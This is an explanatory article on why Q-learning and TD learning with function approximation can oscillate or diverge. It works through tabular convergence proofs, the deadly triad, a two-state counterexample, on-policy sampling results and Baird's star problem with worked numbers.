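# Oscillation and divergence of Q-learning with function approximation

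## Q-learning with a table and with an approximator

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from the rewards that follow its actions. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 Cambridge dissertation. The program estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, corrects its estimates after every step, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. If it stores a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action, the estimates provably converge to the right values. Most interesting problems have far too many situations for that, so the program has to compute its estimates from a smaller set of shared weights, and the guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can then grow without limit, and the program can switch forever between two ways of behaving or settle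 on a bad one.

### States, actions and the Q-function

At each step the program, called an agent, observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and moves to a next state *s′*. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on *s* and *a*. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

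Reward that comes later counts for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted reward of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The best achievable Q-function, written Q∗, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

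Q∗(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max_b Q∗(s′, b) ]

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Anyone who has Q∗ can act optimally, without knowing anything else about the environment, by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This rule is called the greedy policy.

In a small example, a machine is either sound or worn, and its owner can run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 6 and leaves it worn. Running a worn machine earns 1 and leaves it worn. Repairing a machine in either state earns nothing and leaves it sound. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The optimal policy is to run a sound machine and repair a worn one. The optimal values are 8 for running a sound machine, 4 for repairing a sound one, 3 for running a worn one and 4 for repairing a worn one. These values satisfy the Bellman equation.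 For running a sound machine, for example, 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.

### The tabular update and its guarantee

Q-learning starts from arbitrary numbers and moves one of them at a time. After seeing *s*, *a*, *r* and *s′*, it makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). Suppose the table holds 4 for running a sound machine, 3 for repairing a sound one, 2 for repairing a worn one and 1 for running a worn one. The owner runs the sound machine and earns 6. The target is 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, where 2 is the table's estimate of the value of a worn machine. The error is 3, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises from 4 to 4.3. The true value is 8, and the target differs from it because the target includes the table's estimate for the worn machine. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains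 another estimate is called bootstrapping.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table's entries can converge to their optimal values even though the program updates its estimates using other estimates. If rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, every entry converges with probability 1, provided that the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as it needs to from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the later steps small enough for random variation in rewards and next states to average out.

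A constant step size breaks the second condition. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, a survey by Chen and Maguluri (2026) of how fast such methods converge, gives a bound on the expected squared error for that case. The bound shrinks geometrically, but only to a floor proportional to the step size.

Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits is a strong condition, but reply that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. This seems right, because an agent that stops trying an action may never find out that the action was good. The theorem requires little else of the behaviour policy, the rule that picks the actions during learning. A common choice is the ε-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. According to Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous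 Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, the original proof implicitly assumed step sizes fixed in advance, which rules out exploration that responds to experience. His own proof allows such exploration, and also covers rewards that are unbounded but have finite variance.

The theorem holds because the Bellman update is a contraction in the maximum norm when it is applied to all entries at once with the true probabilities, and so without sampling noise. If two tables differ by at most *d* in every entry, their highest entries at any state also differ by at most *d*. The rewards are the same for both tables, and γ multiplies the rest, so after the update the tables differ by at most γ*d*. Since the update leaves Q∗ unchanged, each full update multiplies the largest error in any other table by at most γ.

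In the machine's table above, the errors are 4, 1, 2 and 2. One full update changes the entries to 7, 2, 2 and 2, with errors 1, 2, 2 and 1. The largest error has halved, as guaranteed when γ = 0.5, but the entry for repairing a sound machine got worse (from 3 to 2, when the true value is 4). The guarantee covers only the largest error, which is enough for convergence because further updates keep reducing it, to 1 and then to 0.5.

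Actual Q-learning doesn't have the true probabilities and updates one table entry at a time. Tsitsiklis treats each change as a small, noisy step of the full update and shows that the contraction still ensures convergence despite the noise and the one-at-a-time updates. Watkins and Dayan instead imagine each past experience written on a card and use the deck to build an artificial decision process for which the current table is exactly optimal. As the deck grows, its statistics approach those of the real environment, and the table approaches Q∗.

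Both proofs rely on a table in which updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Watkins and Dayan state that their description assumes a look-up table, and they cite the 1989 dissertation for the point that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### Sharing weights between states

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and an agent will never see most of them even once. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable weights. In the simplest version, the designer describes each state and action by a list of numbers φ(s, a), called features, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

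Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Linear Q-learning keeps the same target and changes the weights instead of an entry:

w ← w + α [ r + γ max_b w · φ(s′, b) − w · φ(s, a) ] φ(s, a)

Each weight changes in proportion to its feature. A table is the special case with one feature per state–action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With fewer features, pairs have to share weights. This sharing is the reason to use an approximator, since it lets experience in one state inform the estimate for another.

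It also means that correcting one value disturbs others. In the machine example, let the value of running the machine when sound be *u* + *v* and the value of repairing it when worn be *u*. Two separate weights hold the remaining values at their correct levels. This approximator can represent the true values exactly, with *u* = *v* = 4. Suppose it starts at *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, so that only the value of running a sound machine is wrong (4 instead of 8). When the owner runs the sound machine, the target is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 and the error is 4, so with α = 0.1, *u* and *v* both rise by 0.4. The value of running a sound machine rises to 4.8, which is closer to the correct value. But the value of repairing a worn machine, which was already correct, also rises, from 4 to 4.4. Because the target includes this second value, it moves from 8 to 8.2.

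If this one update is repeated many times, *u* settles at about 6.67 and *v* at about 2.67. The estimated values are then 9.33 for running a sound machine and 6.67 for repairing a worn one, both too high. A table given the same repeated experience would have settled at 8 and 4.

In practice the owner would also sometimes repair the worn machine, and those updates would lower *u* again. If the steps are small and both kinds of experience continue, the values in this example converge to the correct ones, but only because the features happen to be suitable. Other features, combined with other mixes of experience, produce corrections that reinforce each other instead of balancing.

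### Why this is not gradient descent

The linear update looks like ordinary regression. In regression, each example has a fixed correct answer *y*, and the program moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error between *y* and its prediction. For a linear predictor, that direction is the difference, *y* minus the prediction, times φ(s, a), and the Q-learning step has the same form. Because the correct answers are fixed, the average squared error is a fixed function of the weights, and gradient descent with small enough steps reduces it.

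In Q-learning, the target depends on the weights. If *b* is the best next action, changing the weights moves the prediction through φ(s, a) and the target through γφ(s′, b), so the true gradient of the squared error for one transition points along φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, b). Q-learning drops the second term and treats the target as a constant. Methods that do this are called semi-gradient methods. In the machine example, a step along the full gradient would have raised *u* by 0.2 instead of 0.4, because *u* also appears in the target.

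The steps therefore don't descend a fixed error surface, so the usual argument for convergence doesn't apply. The tabular argument doesn't carry over either. Tsitsiklis notes that the Bellman update for discounted problems is a contraction only in the maximum norm, which measures the single largest error. Fitting shared weights trades errors off against each other, typically by minimising the average of their squares, and this can enlarge the largest one. If the fit enlarges errors by more than γ shrinks them, the combined step need not be a contraction.

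### SARSA and TD(0)

Two close relatives of Q-learning differ from it only in the target, and the difference has large consequences for stability.

SARSA takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It waits until the agent has chosen its next action *a′* and uses the value of that action, where Q-learning would use the highest value:

w ← w + α [ r + γ w · φ(s′, a′) − w · φ(s, a) ] φ(s, a)

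Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, compares the Q-learning and SARSA updates and observes that they often coincide, since an ε-greedy agent usually takes the highest-valued action. They differ when the agent explores. Suppose that all values in the machine example are correct, and that after running the sound machine the owner explores by running the worn one too. The Q-learning target is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, and the SARSA target is 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, combine both methods in one formula by drawing the next action in the target from a policy with its own exploration rate. A rate of zero gives Q-learning, and a rate equal to the agent's actual ε gives SARSA.

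SARSA is an on-policy method because it estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of a greedy policy from data that another policy produced. Singh and colleagues point out that off-policy methods can separate exploration from control, at least conceptually, while a convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify the exploration in more detail.

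TD(0), short for temporal-difference learning in its one-step form, doesn't choose actions at all. Somebody fixes a policy, and TD(0) estimates how much reward each state will bring under it:

w ← w + α [ r + γ w · φ(s′) − w · φ(s) ] φ(s)

TD(0) converges with linear features, suitable step sizes and data from the fixed policy it evaluates, even though its target contains an estimate and its update ignores part of the gradient. Bootstrapping with shared weights therefore does not prevent convergence by itself. It can do so when combined with off-policy data, a combination that researchers call the deadly triad, or when the policy keeps changing during learning. Gordon explains the second case for SARSA: while the policy stays fixed, each update pulls the weights towards one resting point, but every new policy has a new resting point, so the weights may keep moving towards one after another.

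### Four ways a run can end

With an approximator, a run of Q-learning or SARSA may converge to a good policy, or to a bad one that is worse than others the agent could have represented. Its weights may also stay bounded without ever settling, often with the greedy policy switching back and forth. Or it may diverge, with the weights or values growing without limit. Gordon proves that SARSA with linear features stays within a bounded region if it changes its policy only between episodes, though it may never settle. Linear Q-learning has no such general guarantee, and the standard example of its divergence is the star-shaped problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995.

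The size of the errors in the values does not determine how good the greedy policy is, so it matters whether someone measures the values or the policy. After the repeated updates described earlier, two of the machine's values were far too high, but the greedy policy was still optimal because running a sound machine and repairing a worn one still had the highest values in their states. Smaller errors can lead to a worse policy. If the estimates for the worn machine were 3.4 for repairing and 3.6 for running, each off by only 0.6, the greedy policy would run the worn machine forever and collect a discounted reward of 2 instead of the 4 available. Gopalan and Thoppe note that multiplying all the weights of a linear approximator by the same positive number does not change the greedy policy, so the values can in principle grow without limit while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

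Gopalan and Thoppe also show that the same initial weights can lead to different bounded outcomes. They ran a linear variant of DQN, the deep-network form of Q-learning, three times on a problem with two states and two actions. They chose the shared initial weights so that the greedy policy was already optimal. One run ended at the optimal policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies. Two of the three runs therefore left the agent with a worse policy than it began with. A richer approximator couldn't have helped, because the features could already represent Q∗ exactly.

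Much of the evidence about these failures consists of counterexamples like this one, in which the algorithm fails on a small problem with particular features and a particular source of data. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that linear Q-learning always converges. Counterexamples do not show how often the algorithm fails on problems people want to solve, because researchers look for problems that make it fail instead of choosing them at random. Similarly, the three runs of Gopalan and Thoppe prove that each of the three endings can happen but provide very little evidence of how likely each one is.

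## Unbounded growth in a two-state example

Divergence can occur with only two states and a single weight *w*. Let the estimated value be *w* for state 1 and 2*w* for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The true value of both states is therefore zero, which the approximator can represent exactly by setting *w* = 0. The example comes from *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996), which shows that a least-squares algorithm can diverge on it. Linear Q-learning can diverge on it too, with simpler arithmetic.

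Each state has only one action, so the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken over a single value. As Bertsekas (1995) points out in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, TD(0) is the special case of Q-learning with one action per state, so both methods behave the same way in this example.

Suppose first that the program updates only state 1. The target is γ × 2*w* and the prediction is *w*, so the error is (2γ − 1)*w*. The feature of state 1 is 1, and the update is:

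w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

If γ is greater than 1/2, the factor in square brackets is greater than 1, and every update takes *w* further from the correct value. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the factor is 1.08. Direct calculation from a starting value of 1 gives:

| Updates of state 1 | Value of state 1 (*w*) | Value of state 2 (2*w*) | Target for state 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
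| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.94 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 2.27 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 3.89 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 84.4 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 3,960 | 1,760 |

Each update moves the estimate for state 1 a tenth of the way to its target. It also moves the estimate for state 2 twice as far, and the target depends on the estimate for state 2. The first update raises *w* by 0.08 and the target by 0.144, so the gap between the estimate for state 1 and its target widens and the next correction is larger.

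A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive α. Ordinary regression can also diverge when the steps are too large, but a small enough step prevents this. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the conditions of the tabular theorem, but with γ = 0.9, *w* still reaches about 270 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing.

### Updating both states

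Leaving out state 2 is a harsh test, because experience in state 2 pulls *w* back down. Its target is 2γ*w* and its prediction is 2*w*, so the error is −2(1 − γ)*w*. The feature is 2, which doubles the change:

w ← [1 − 4α(1 − γ)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this factor is 0.96. One update of each state multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, so the growth from updating state 1 still outweighs the shrinkage from updating state 2.

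Now let a fraction d₁ of the updates go to state 1 and the remaining fraction d₂ to state 2. The average update is:

w ← w + α [ d₁(2γ − 1) − 4d₂(1 − γ) ] w

The weight grows on average when d₁(2γ − 1) is greater than 4d₂(1 − γ). Since d₂ = 1 − d₁, this happens when d₁ exceeds 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). If both states are updated equally often, the weight therefore grows when γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.9, it grows when state 1 receives more than a third of the updates, and at γ = 0.99, about 4% is enough. At γ = 0.5 or below, the weight doesn't grow under any mixture of updates.

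The threshold falls because the correction at state 2 is proportional to 1 − γ and fades as γ approaches 1, while the push at state 1 gets stronger. This matters because, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remark, discount factors close to 1 are the most common in practice. They used 0.9999 for Tetris. In the two-state example, that discount factor would put the threshold at 4 updates in 10,000, although growth just above the threshold would be very slow.

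These thresholds apply to the average update. In a random sequence of updates, the factors multiply, so updates that increase the weight and updates that decrease it don't cancel exactly, even when the average change is zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the weight grows over a typical long run only when d₁ is above about 0.347, slightly higher than the average-update threshold of one third. The two thresholds converge as α approaches zero.

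*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses the same two states with γ = 0.99 and frequencies of 0.99 for state 1 and 0.01 for state 2. The bracket in the average update is then 0.9702 − 0.0004, or about 0.97, and with α = 0.1 the weight doubles roughly every seven or eight updates. These lopsided frequencies make the weight grow quickly, but it would still diverge if the frequency of state 1 were only 0.04.

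The mismatch in frequencies arises naturally in Kang's work on inferring people's preferences from records of their decisions. One method estimates the value of always taking a designated action in each state. The records come from people who chose among all the actions, so the states may appear in the data at different frequencies than they would if someone always took the designated actions.

### The least-squares version

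Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's own algorithm doesn't take small steps. It computes the targets for all states from the current weight, then picks the new weight that fits those targets with the smallest total squared error, and repeats. This procedure is a form of fitted value iteration. Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 2γ*w*, and the new weight *w′* minimises:

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

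Setting the derivative to zero gives 5*w′* = 6γ*w*. Every round therefore multiplies the weight by 6γ/5, which exceeds 1 when γ exceeds 5/6.

This is the same threshold as for small updates at equal frequencies, because the average update at d₁ = d₂ = 1/2 moves *w* a fraction 5α/2 of the way towards the least-squares answer, 6γ*w*/5. If that answer is further from zero than *w* is, the small updates also move *w* away from zero.

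The least-squares version fails even though its targets contain no sampling noise, it updates every state in every round, it solves each regression exactly, and its features can represent the true values perfectly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy add that similar examples exist with several actions per state, where the method can produce poor policies despite features that could represent the right values.

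Many deep-learning programs try to prevent divergence by computing their targets from a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that they refresh at intervals. Kang proves that if a program fits its weights completely before each refresh, the successive copies are exactly the weights produced by successive rounds of fitted value iteration. Freezing the targets therefore doesn't prevent divergence in this example. With Kang's frequencies and discount factor, each refresh would multiply the weight by about 1.94.

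### Two measures of error

The two halves of a least-squares round each reduce error, but by different measures. The calculation below follows one round with γ = 0.9, starting from *w* = 1. The true values are zero, so the estimates are also the errors.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.48 |
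| After the least-squares fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 5.83 |

The Bellman update multiplies the largest error by 0.9, as the contraction argument for tables guarantees. But it gives both states an error of 0.9 times that of state 2, which raises the sum of squared errors. The fit then lowers this sum, though not to its starting value, and in doing so raises the largest error above where it started.

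The Bellman update is guaranteed to shrink distances in the maximum norm, whereas a least-squares fit with linear features never increases distances in a squared norm that weights each state by its frequency in the data. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, call this a norm mismatch and note that the combined step may not be a contraction in any norm.

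The mismatch removes the guarantee, but it doesn't always cause growth. At γ = 0.8, the same two halves with the same two norms multiply *w* by 0.96 per round, so the values converge. Fu and colleagues saw divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments with small neural networks.

### Sampling from the policy's own long-run distribution

By the mid-1990s, researchers had published several failures of this kind. Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore reported failures of fitted value iteration in 1995, and counterexamples by Gordon, Baird, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy appeared at about the same time. Yet TD learning had also had successes, notably in backgammon. Richard Sutton, who had introduced TD learning in 1988, suggested that the successful programs sampled states by following the system from one state to the next, while the failed ones updated states at frequencies chosen independently of how the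 system moves.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved this suggestion correct in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. In the acknowledgements, they thank Sutton for prompting the work by pointing out that their 1996 counterexample disappears under this kind of sampling.

The theorem concerns linear TD(0) with a fixed policy. In its simplest form, it assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other under that policy. In the long run, the system spends a definite fraction of its time in each state, so a program that learns from one endless run updates each state in that proportion. With these updates, the weights converge with probability 1 if the features are linearly independent and the step sizes are fixed in advance, never increase, and meet the two conditions of the tabular theorem.

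The proof, which Kang gives in compact form, relies on the fact that if the current state is distributed according to the long-run frequencies, so is the next state. The average squared error is therefore the same at both. For a fixed policy, the Bellman update replaces the error at each state with γ times the average error at its possible successors. Averaging can't raise the mean squared error, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so the Bellman update now contracts in the frequency-weighted squared norm. The fit can't increase the error in this norm, so the combined step contracts as well.

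The two-state example with equal frequencies lacks this property, because half of the updates take place in state 2 while every transition leads there. Now change the environment so that state 2 leads back to state 1. The system alternates between the two, and equal frequencies have become its true long-run frequencies. (The original theorem also assumes that the system doesn't cycle with a fixed period, as this one does, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say they assumed it only to simplify the exposition.)

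With γ = 0.9 and *w* = 1, the Bellman update now changes the values from 1 and 2 to 1.8 and 0.9, and the sum of squares falls from 5 to 4.05. The fit gives *w* = 0.72. Each round multiplies *w* by 4γ/5, which is below 1 for any γ. Only the transition out of state 2 has changed; the features and frequencies are the same as before. Whether a set of frequencies is safe therefore depends on whether it matches the way the policy moves through the states.

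The limit is the point that a Bellman update followed by a weighted fit leaves unchanged. If the features can represent the true values, the limit is exact. Otherwise its error, in the weighted norm, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 10. A footnote in the 1997 article gives a tighter bound, due to V. Papavassiliou. For TD(0), its factor is 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3 at γ = 0.9.

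*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the shorter conference version of the same work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, gives a converse. For any sampling distribution that differs from the long-run one, there is a system with those long-run frequencies, and a set of linear features, for which TD(0) diverges. This is a worst-case result. In the original two-state system, the long-run frequencies are 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, yet with γ = 0.9 the program can spend a quarter of its updates on state 1 and still converge.

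The convergence theorem covers only linear function approximation and the evaluation of one fixed policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open what happens when the greedy policy keeps changing, as it can in Q-learning with several actions. Their 1997 article also gives a nonlinear approximator, whose possible value functions form a spiral, for which TD(0) diverges even when states are sampled by following the policy.

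### Removing one ingredient at a time

The two-state example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. It is small enough to remove them one at a time, and removing any one stops the growth. Together they make divergence possible for a linear method but don't guarantee it, as shown by the case with a quarter of the updates on state 1. Whether divergence happens depends on γ, the features and the update frequencies.

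Without function approximation, each state has its own table entry. Suppose the entries start at 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, updating only state 1 makes its entry converge to 1.8. This value is wrong because the entry for state 2 is still wrong, but it can't grow without bound because updating state 1 no longer changes the target. If the program keeps updating both entries, they converge to zero regardless of how it divides the updates between them.

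Some function approximators prevent this divergence, as a table does. If the value of state 2 is *kw* instead of 2*w*, updating state 1 increases *w* only when γ*k* is greater than 1, meaning that raising the estimate for state 1 raises the discounted estimate for state 2 by more. When both states share the value *w*, *k* is 1 and every update shrinks *w*. More generally, approximators that only average stored values are safe in this way.

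This example has only one action, so it is off-policy only in how often each state appears in the data, which is unusual. If the program follows the system from state 1, it updates state 1 once and then only state 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, *w* rises from 1 to 1.08 on the first update and then falls by 4% on each later one.

An experimenter could accidentally undo this by cutting each run short and starting again from state 1. With one update of state 2 per run, the weight grows by about 3.7% per run and diverges. With two, it shrinks by about 0.5% per run. The one-update schedule produces the same sequence of states, 1, 2, 1, 2, as the modified environment in which state 2 leads back to state 1. In that environment, however, the target for state 2 is 0.9*w*, so one update of each state multiplies *w* by 0.84. Restarting leaves the target at 1.8*w*, so the same two updates multiply *w*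 by 1.037.

The program can avoid bootstrapping by waiting for the rewards that follow each state and using them as the target. In the example these rewards are all zero, so the target is always zero. An update of state 1 then multiplies *w* by 1 − α, and an update of state 2 multiplies it by 1 − 4α. If α is below 1/2, *w* converges to zero under any mixture of the two updates. This is ordinary regression with fixed targets, and how often each state is updated affects only the speed of convergence.

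Removing bootstrapping can also improve accuracy where TD(0) is stable. Bertsekas studied a chain of 50 states in which state *i* leads to state *i* − 1 until the run ends at 0, with a cost for each step and no discounting. Every run starts at state 50, so the sampling is on-policy. The estimated total cost from state *i* is *i* × *w*. In one case, the step out of state 50 costs −49 and every other step costs 1, so the true total cost is *i* for states 1 to 49 and zero for state 50.

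TD(1), the variant that uses complete observed costs, converges to the least-squares fit, *w* ≈ 0.94 by Bertsekas's formula. TD(0) converges to *w* ≈ −0.96. At state 49 the true cost is 49, but the TD(0) estimate is about −47. In this chain TD(0) weights the cost of each step by the number of the state where the step begins, so the single cost of −49 at state 50 outweighs the other 49 steps combined. The error bound of 1/(1 − γ) is infinite without discounting, so it doesn't limit the error here.

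Researchers have kept bootstrapping anyway, mostly because it speeds up learning. TD(0) and TD(1) are the ends of a family, TD(λ), in which λ sets how much the program relies on observed outcomes instead of its own estimates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which setting λ below 1 made learning converge considerably faster. Bertsekas notes that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, an early success in the field, played better after training with small values of λ than with large ones.

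## Baird's star problem

The star problem shows that values can diverge even with a richer approximator than the single weight of the two-state example. The values can grow without limit even though the problem has more weights than states, its features can represent every possible value function, and the program updates all states equally often. Baird (1995) argued in *Residual Algorithms* that methods with guaranteed convergence for tables can become unstable even with a linear approximator, and proposed algorithms that follow a true error gradient instead.

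### Six states and seven weights

Each of the six states, including state 6 itself, leads to state 6 with certainty, and every reward is zero. A drawing of the problem has states 1 to 5 around the outside with arrows pointing in to state 6, hence the name. There is nothing to choose, so Q-learning and TD(0) coincide, as they did in the two-state example. The estimates use seven weights, *w₀* to *w₆*:

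V(i) = w₀ + 2wᵢ for states 1 to 5

V(6) = 2w₀ + w₆

The true value of every state is zero, and the approximator gives exactly that when all the weights are zero. It can also produce any other six values, because for any fixed *w₀*, each state's own weight can be set to give that state the required value. The feature vectors of the six states are therefore linearly independent.

The states share only the weight *w₀*. Suppose state 6 has a high positive estimate and the outer states have low ones. Each outer state's target, γV(6), is above its estimate, so each outer update raises *w₀*. State 6 has the same target, but its estimate is slightly above that target, so its update lowers *w₀*. If all states are updated equally often, *w₀* rises five times for each time it falls. Since V(6) includes the term 2*w₀*, it rises too, which raises the target for every state.

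Suppose γ = 0.99, α = 0.1, and every weight starts at 1 except *w₆*, which starts at 10. Each outer state then has the value 3, and state 6 has the value 12. The target for all six states is 11.88, so the error is 8.88 in each outer state and −0.12 in state 6. In one sweep, the program computes all six updates from these weights and then applies them together.

Each outer state adds 0.888 to *w₀*, and state 6 subtracts 0.024, so *w₀* rises from 1 to 5.416. The outer states' own weights rise to 2.776, while *w₆* slips to 9.988. The outer estimates are now 10.97, close to their old target of 11.88. But the estimate for state 6 has gone up from 12 to 20.82, although its own update was in the right direction. The new target is 20.61, and the outer states are further from it (9.64) than they were from the old one (8.88). Direct calculation gives the later sweeps:

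| Sweeps | Value of each outer state | Value of state 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| 10 | 118 | 138 |
| 50 | 2,320 | 2,480 |
| 100 | 11,200 | 11,400 |
| 150 | −98,200 | −108,000 |
| 200 | −1,230,000 | −1,290,000 |

The updates themselves cause the change of sign, not rounding error. The outer values slowly gain on the value of state 6, and after about 100 sweeps they exceed the target. The five updates that had raised *w₀* then lower it, and the values fall through zero to a trough about 184 times as deep as the first peak was high. They then climb again, and each swing is larger than the last. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020), which reproduces a seven-state star from Baird's 1999 thesis, also reports that the values and weights oscillate.

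### The threshold at γ = 14/15

The discount factor at which growth begins can be calculated from how much each update changes the estimates of other states. An error of δ in an outer state changes *w₀* by αδ and the state's own weight by 2αδ. This changes the state's own estimate by 5αδ, each of the other four outer estimates by αδ, and the estimate for state 6 by 2αδ. An error of δ in state 6 changes its own estimate by 5αδ and each outer estimate by 2αδ.

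Let Vₒ be the common value of the outer states. (If they start out different, the differences die away, because each state's own weight corrects them.) In one sweep, each outer estimate feels its own error five times over and those of its four neighbours once each, which makes nine. State 6 feels all five outer errors twice, which makes ten. If the steps are small and one unit of time is the number of sweeps in which the step sizes add up to 1, the values follow these equations:

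dVₒ/dt = 9(γV₆ − Vₒ) − 2(1 − γ)V₆ = −9Vₒ + (11γ − 2)V₆

dV₆/dt = 10(γV₆ − Vₒ) − 5(1 − γ)V₆ = −10Vₒ + (15γ − 5)V₆

Solutions to a pair of linear equations like this return to zero from every starting point if the trace of the matrix is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace here is −9 + 15γ − 5 = 15γ − 14. The determinant is −9(15γ − 5) + 10(11γ − 2) = 25(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. The outcome therefore depends on the trace, which becomes positive and causes growth when γ exceeds 14/15, or about 0.933.

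The instability arises because updating the outer states also moves their target. When the outer estimates move by 9 towards the target, the estimate for state 6 moves by 10, and the target by 10γ. If γ is 0.9 or less, the target moves no farther than the outer estimates and no growth occurs, even if the program hardly ever updates state 6. If γ is larger, enough updates of state 6 can still prevent growth. If state 6 receives *n* updates for every one that each outer state receives, the trace becomes 10γ − 9 − 5n(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is positive until *n* reaches 18, so state 6 would need at least 78% of all updates to stop the growth.

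Just above 14/15, the values swing more and more widely, as in the table. Above about 0.992, the matrix no longer produces repeated swings, and if state 6 starts far enough above the outer states, all the values rise forever.

The spare weight is not essential to this. Without *w₆*, the value of state 6 is 2*w₀*, and six weights match six values exactly. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 13/14 (about 0.929), slightly lower than before.

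### Small steps and complete fits

Unlike the two-state example, the star problem converges when the program fits its targets as well as it can in every round. The star's features can represent any set of values, so a complete least-squares fit reproduces the targets exactly. Each round is then the same Bellman update that a table would make, and the largest error shrinks by the factor γ. The star diverges only because Q-learning takes partial steps. Each step changes the estimates of other states, and the program computes its next targets from those changed estimates.

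Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, study a version of Baird's star with seven states and two actions. It has 14 state–action pairs and 14 linearly independent features, so the approximator is equivalent to a table up to a change of basis. They find it surprising that Q-learning still diverges. The correct values are the only solution to the equation Q-learning is meant to solve, and fitting the approximator fully to each new set of targets would converge to them. In their simulations, ordinary Q-learning diverges on this star, but Q-learning with a target network converges.

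The two examples therefore fail for different reasons, although both combine the same three ingredients of the deadly triad. The star also shows that a table's ability to represent every value function does not fully explain its stability, because an approximator with the same ability can still diverge if correcting one value changes the others.

### The version with two actions

The first star has no actions to choose, so it is a prediction problem. In the Q-learning version, every state has two actions. The solid action leads to state 6, and the dotted action leads to one of the other five states at random. All rewards are still zero. A fixed behaviour policy picks the solid action with probability 1/6 and the dotted action with probability 5/6. The Q-values can diverge even if the step sizes slowly decrease, as in the two-state example.

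These probabilities make the agent visit all states equally often. It enters state 6 with probability 1/6 and each outer state with probability 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6. Since it tries the solid action equally often in each state, it also updates the six solid values equally often.

In this version, the solid actions have the values that the states had in the first example, w₀ + 2wᵢ for the outer states and 2w₀ + w₆ for state 6, and each dotted action has its own weight. A solid action always leads to state 6, so its target is γ times the higher of the two action values there. As long as the solid value is higher, the target is γ(2w₀ + w₆), as before, and the solid values follow the same equations as the state values in the first example. The dotted updates don't interfere because they change only their own weights.

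Learning is now off-policy in the usual sense. The greedy policy takes the solid action in every state and would stay in state 6 forever, while under the behaviour policy the agent is in other states five sixths of the time.

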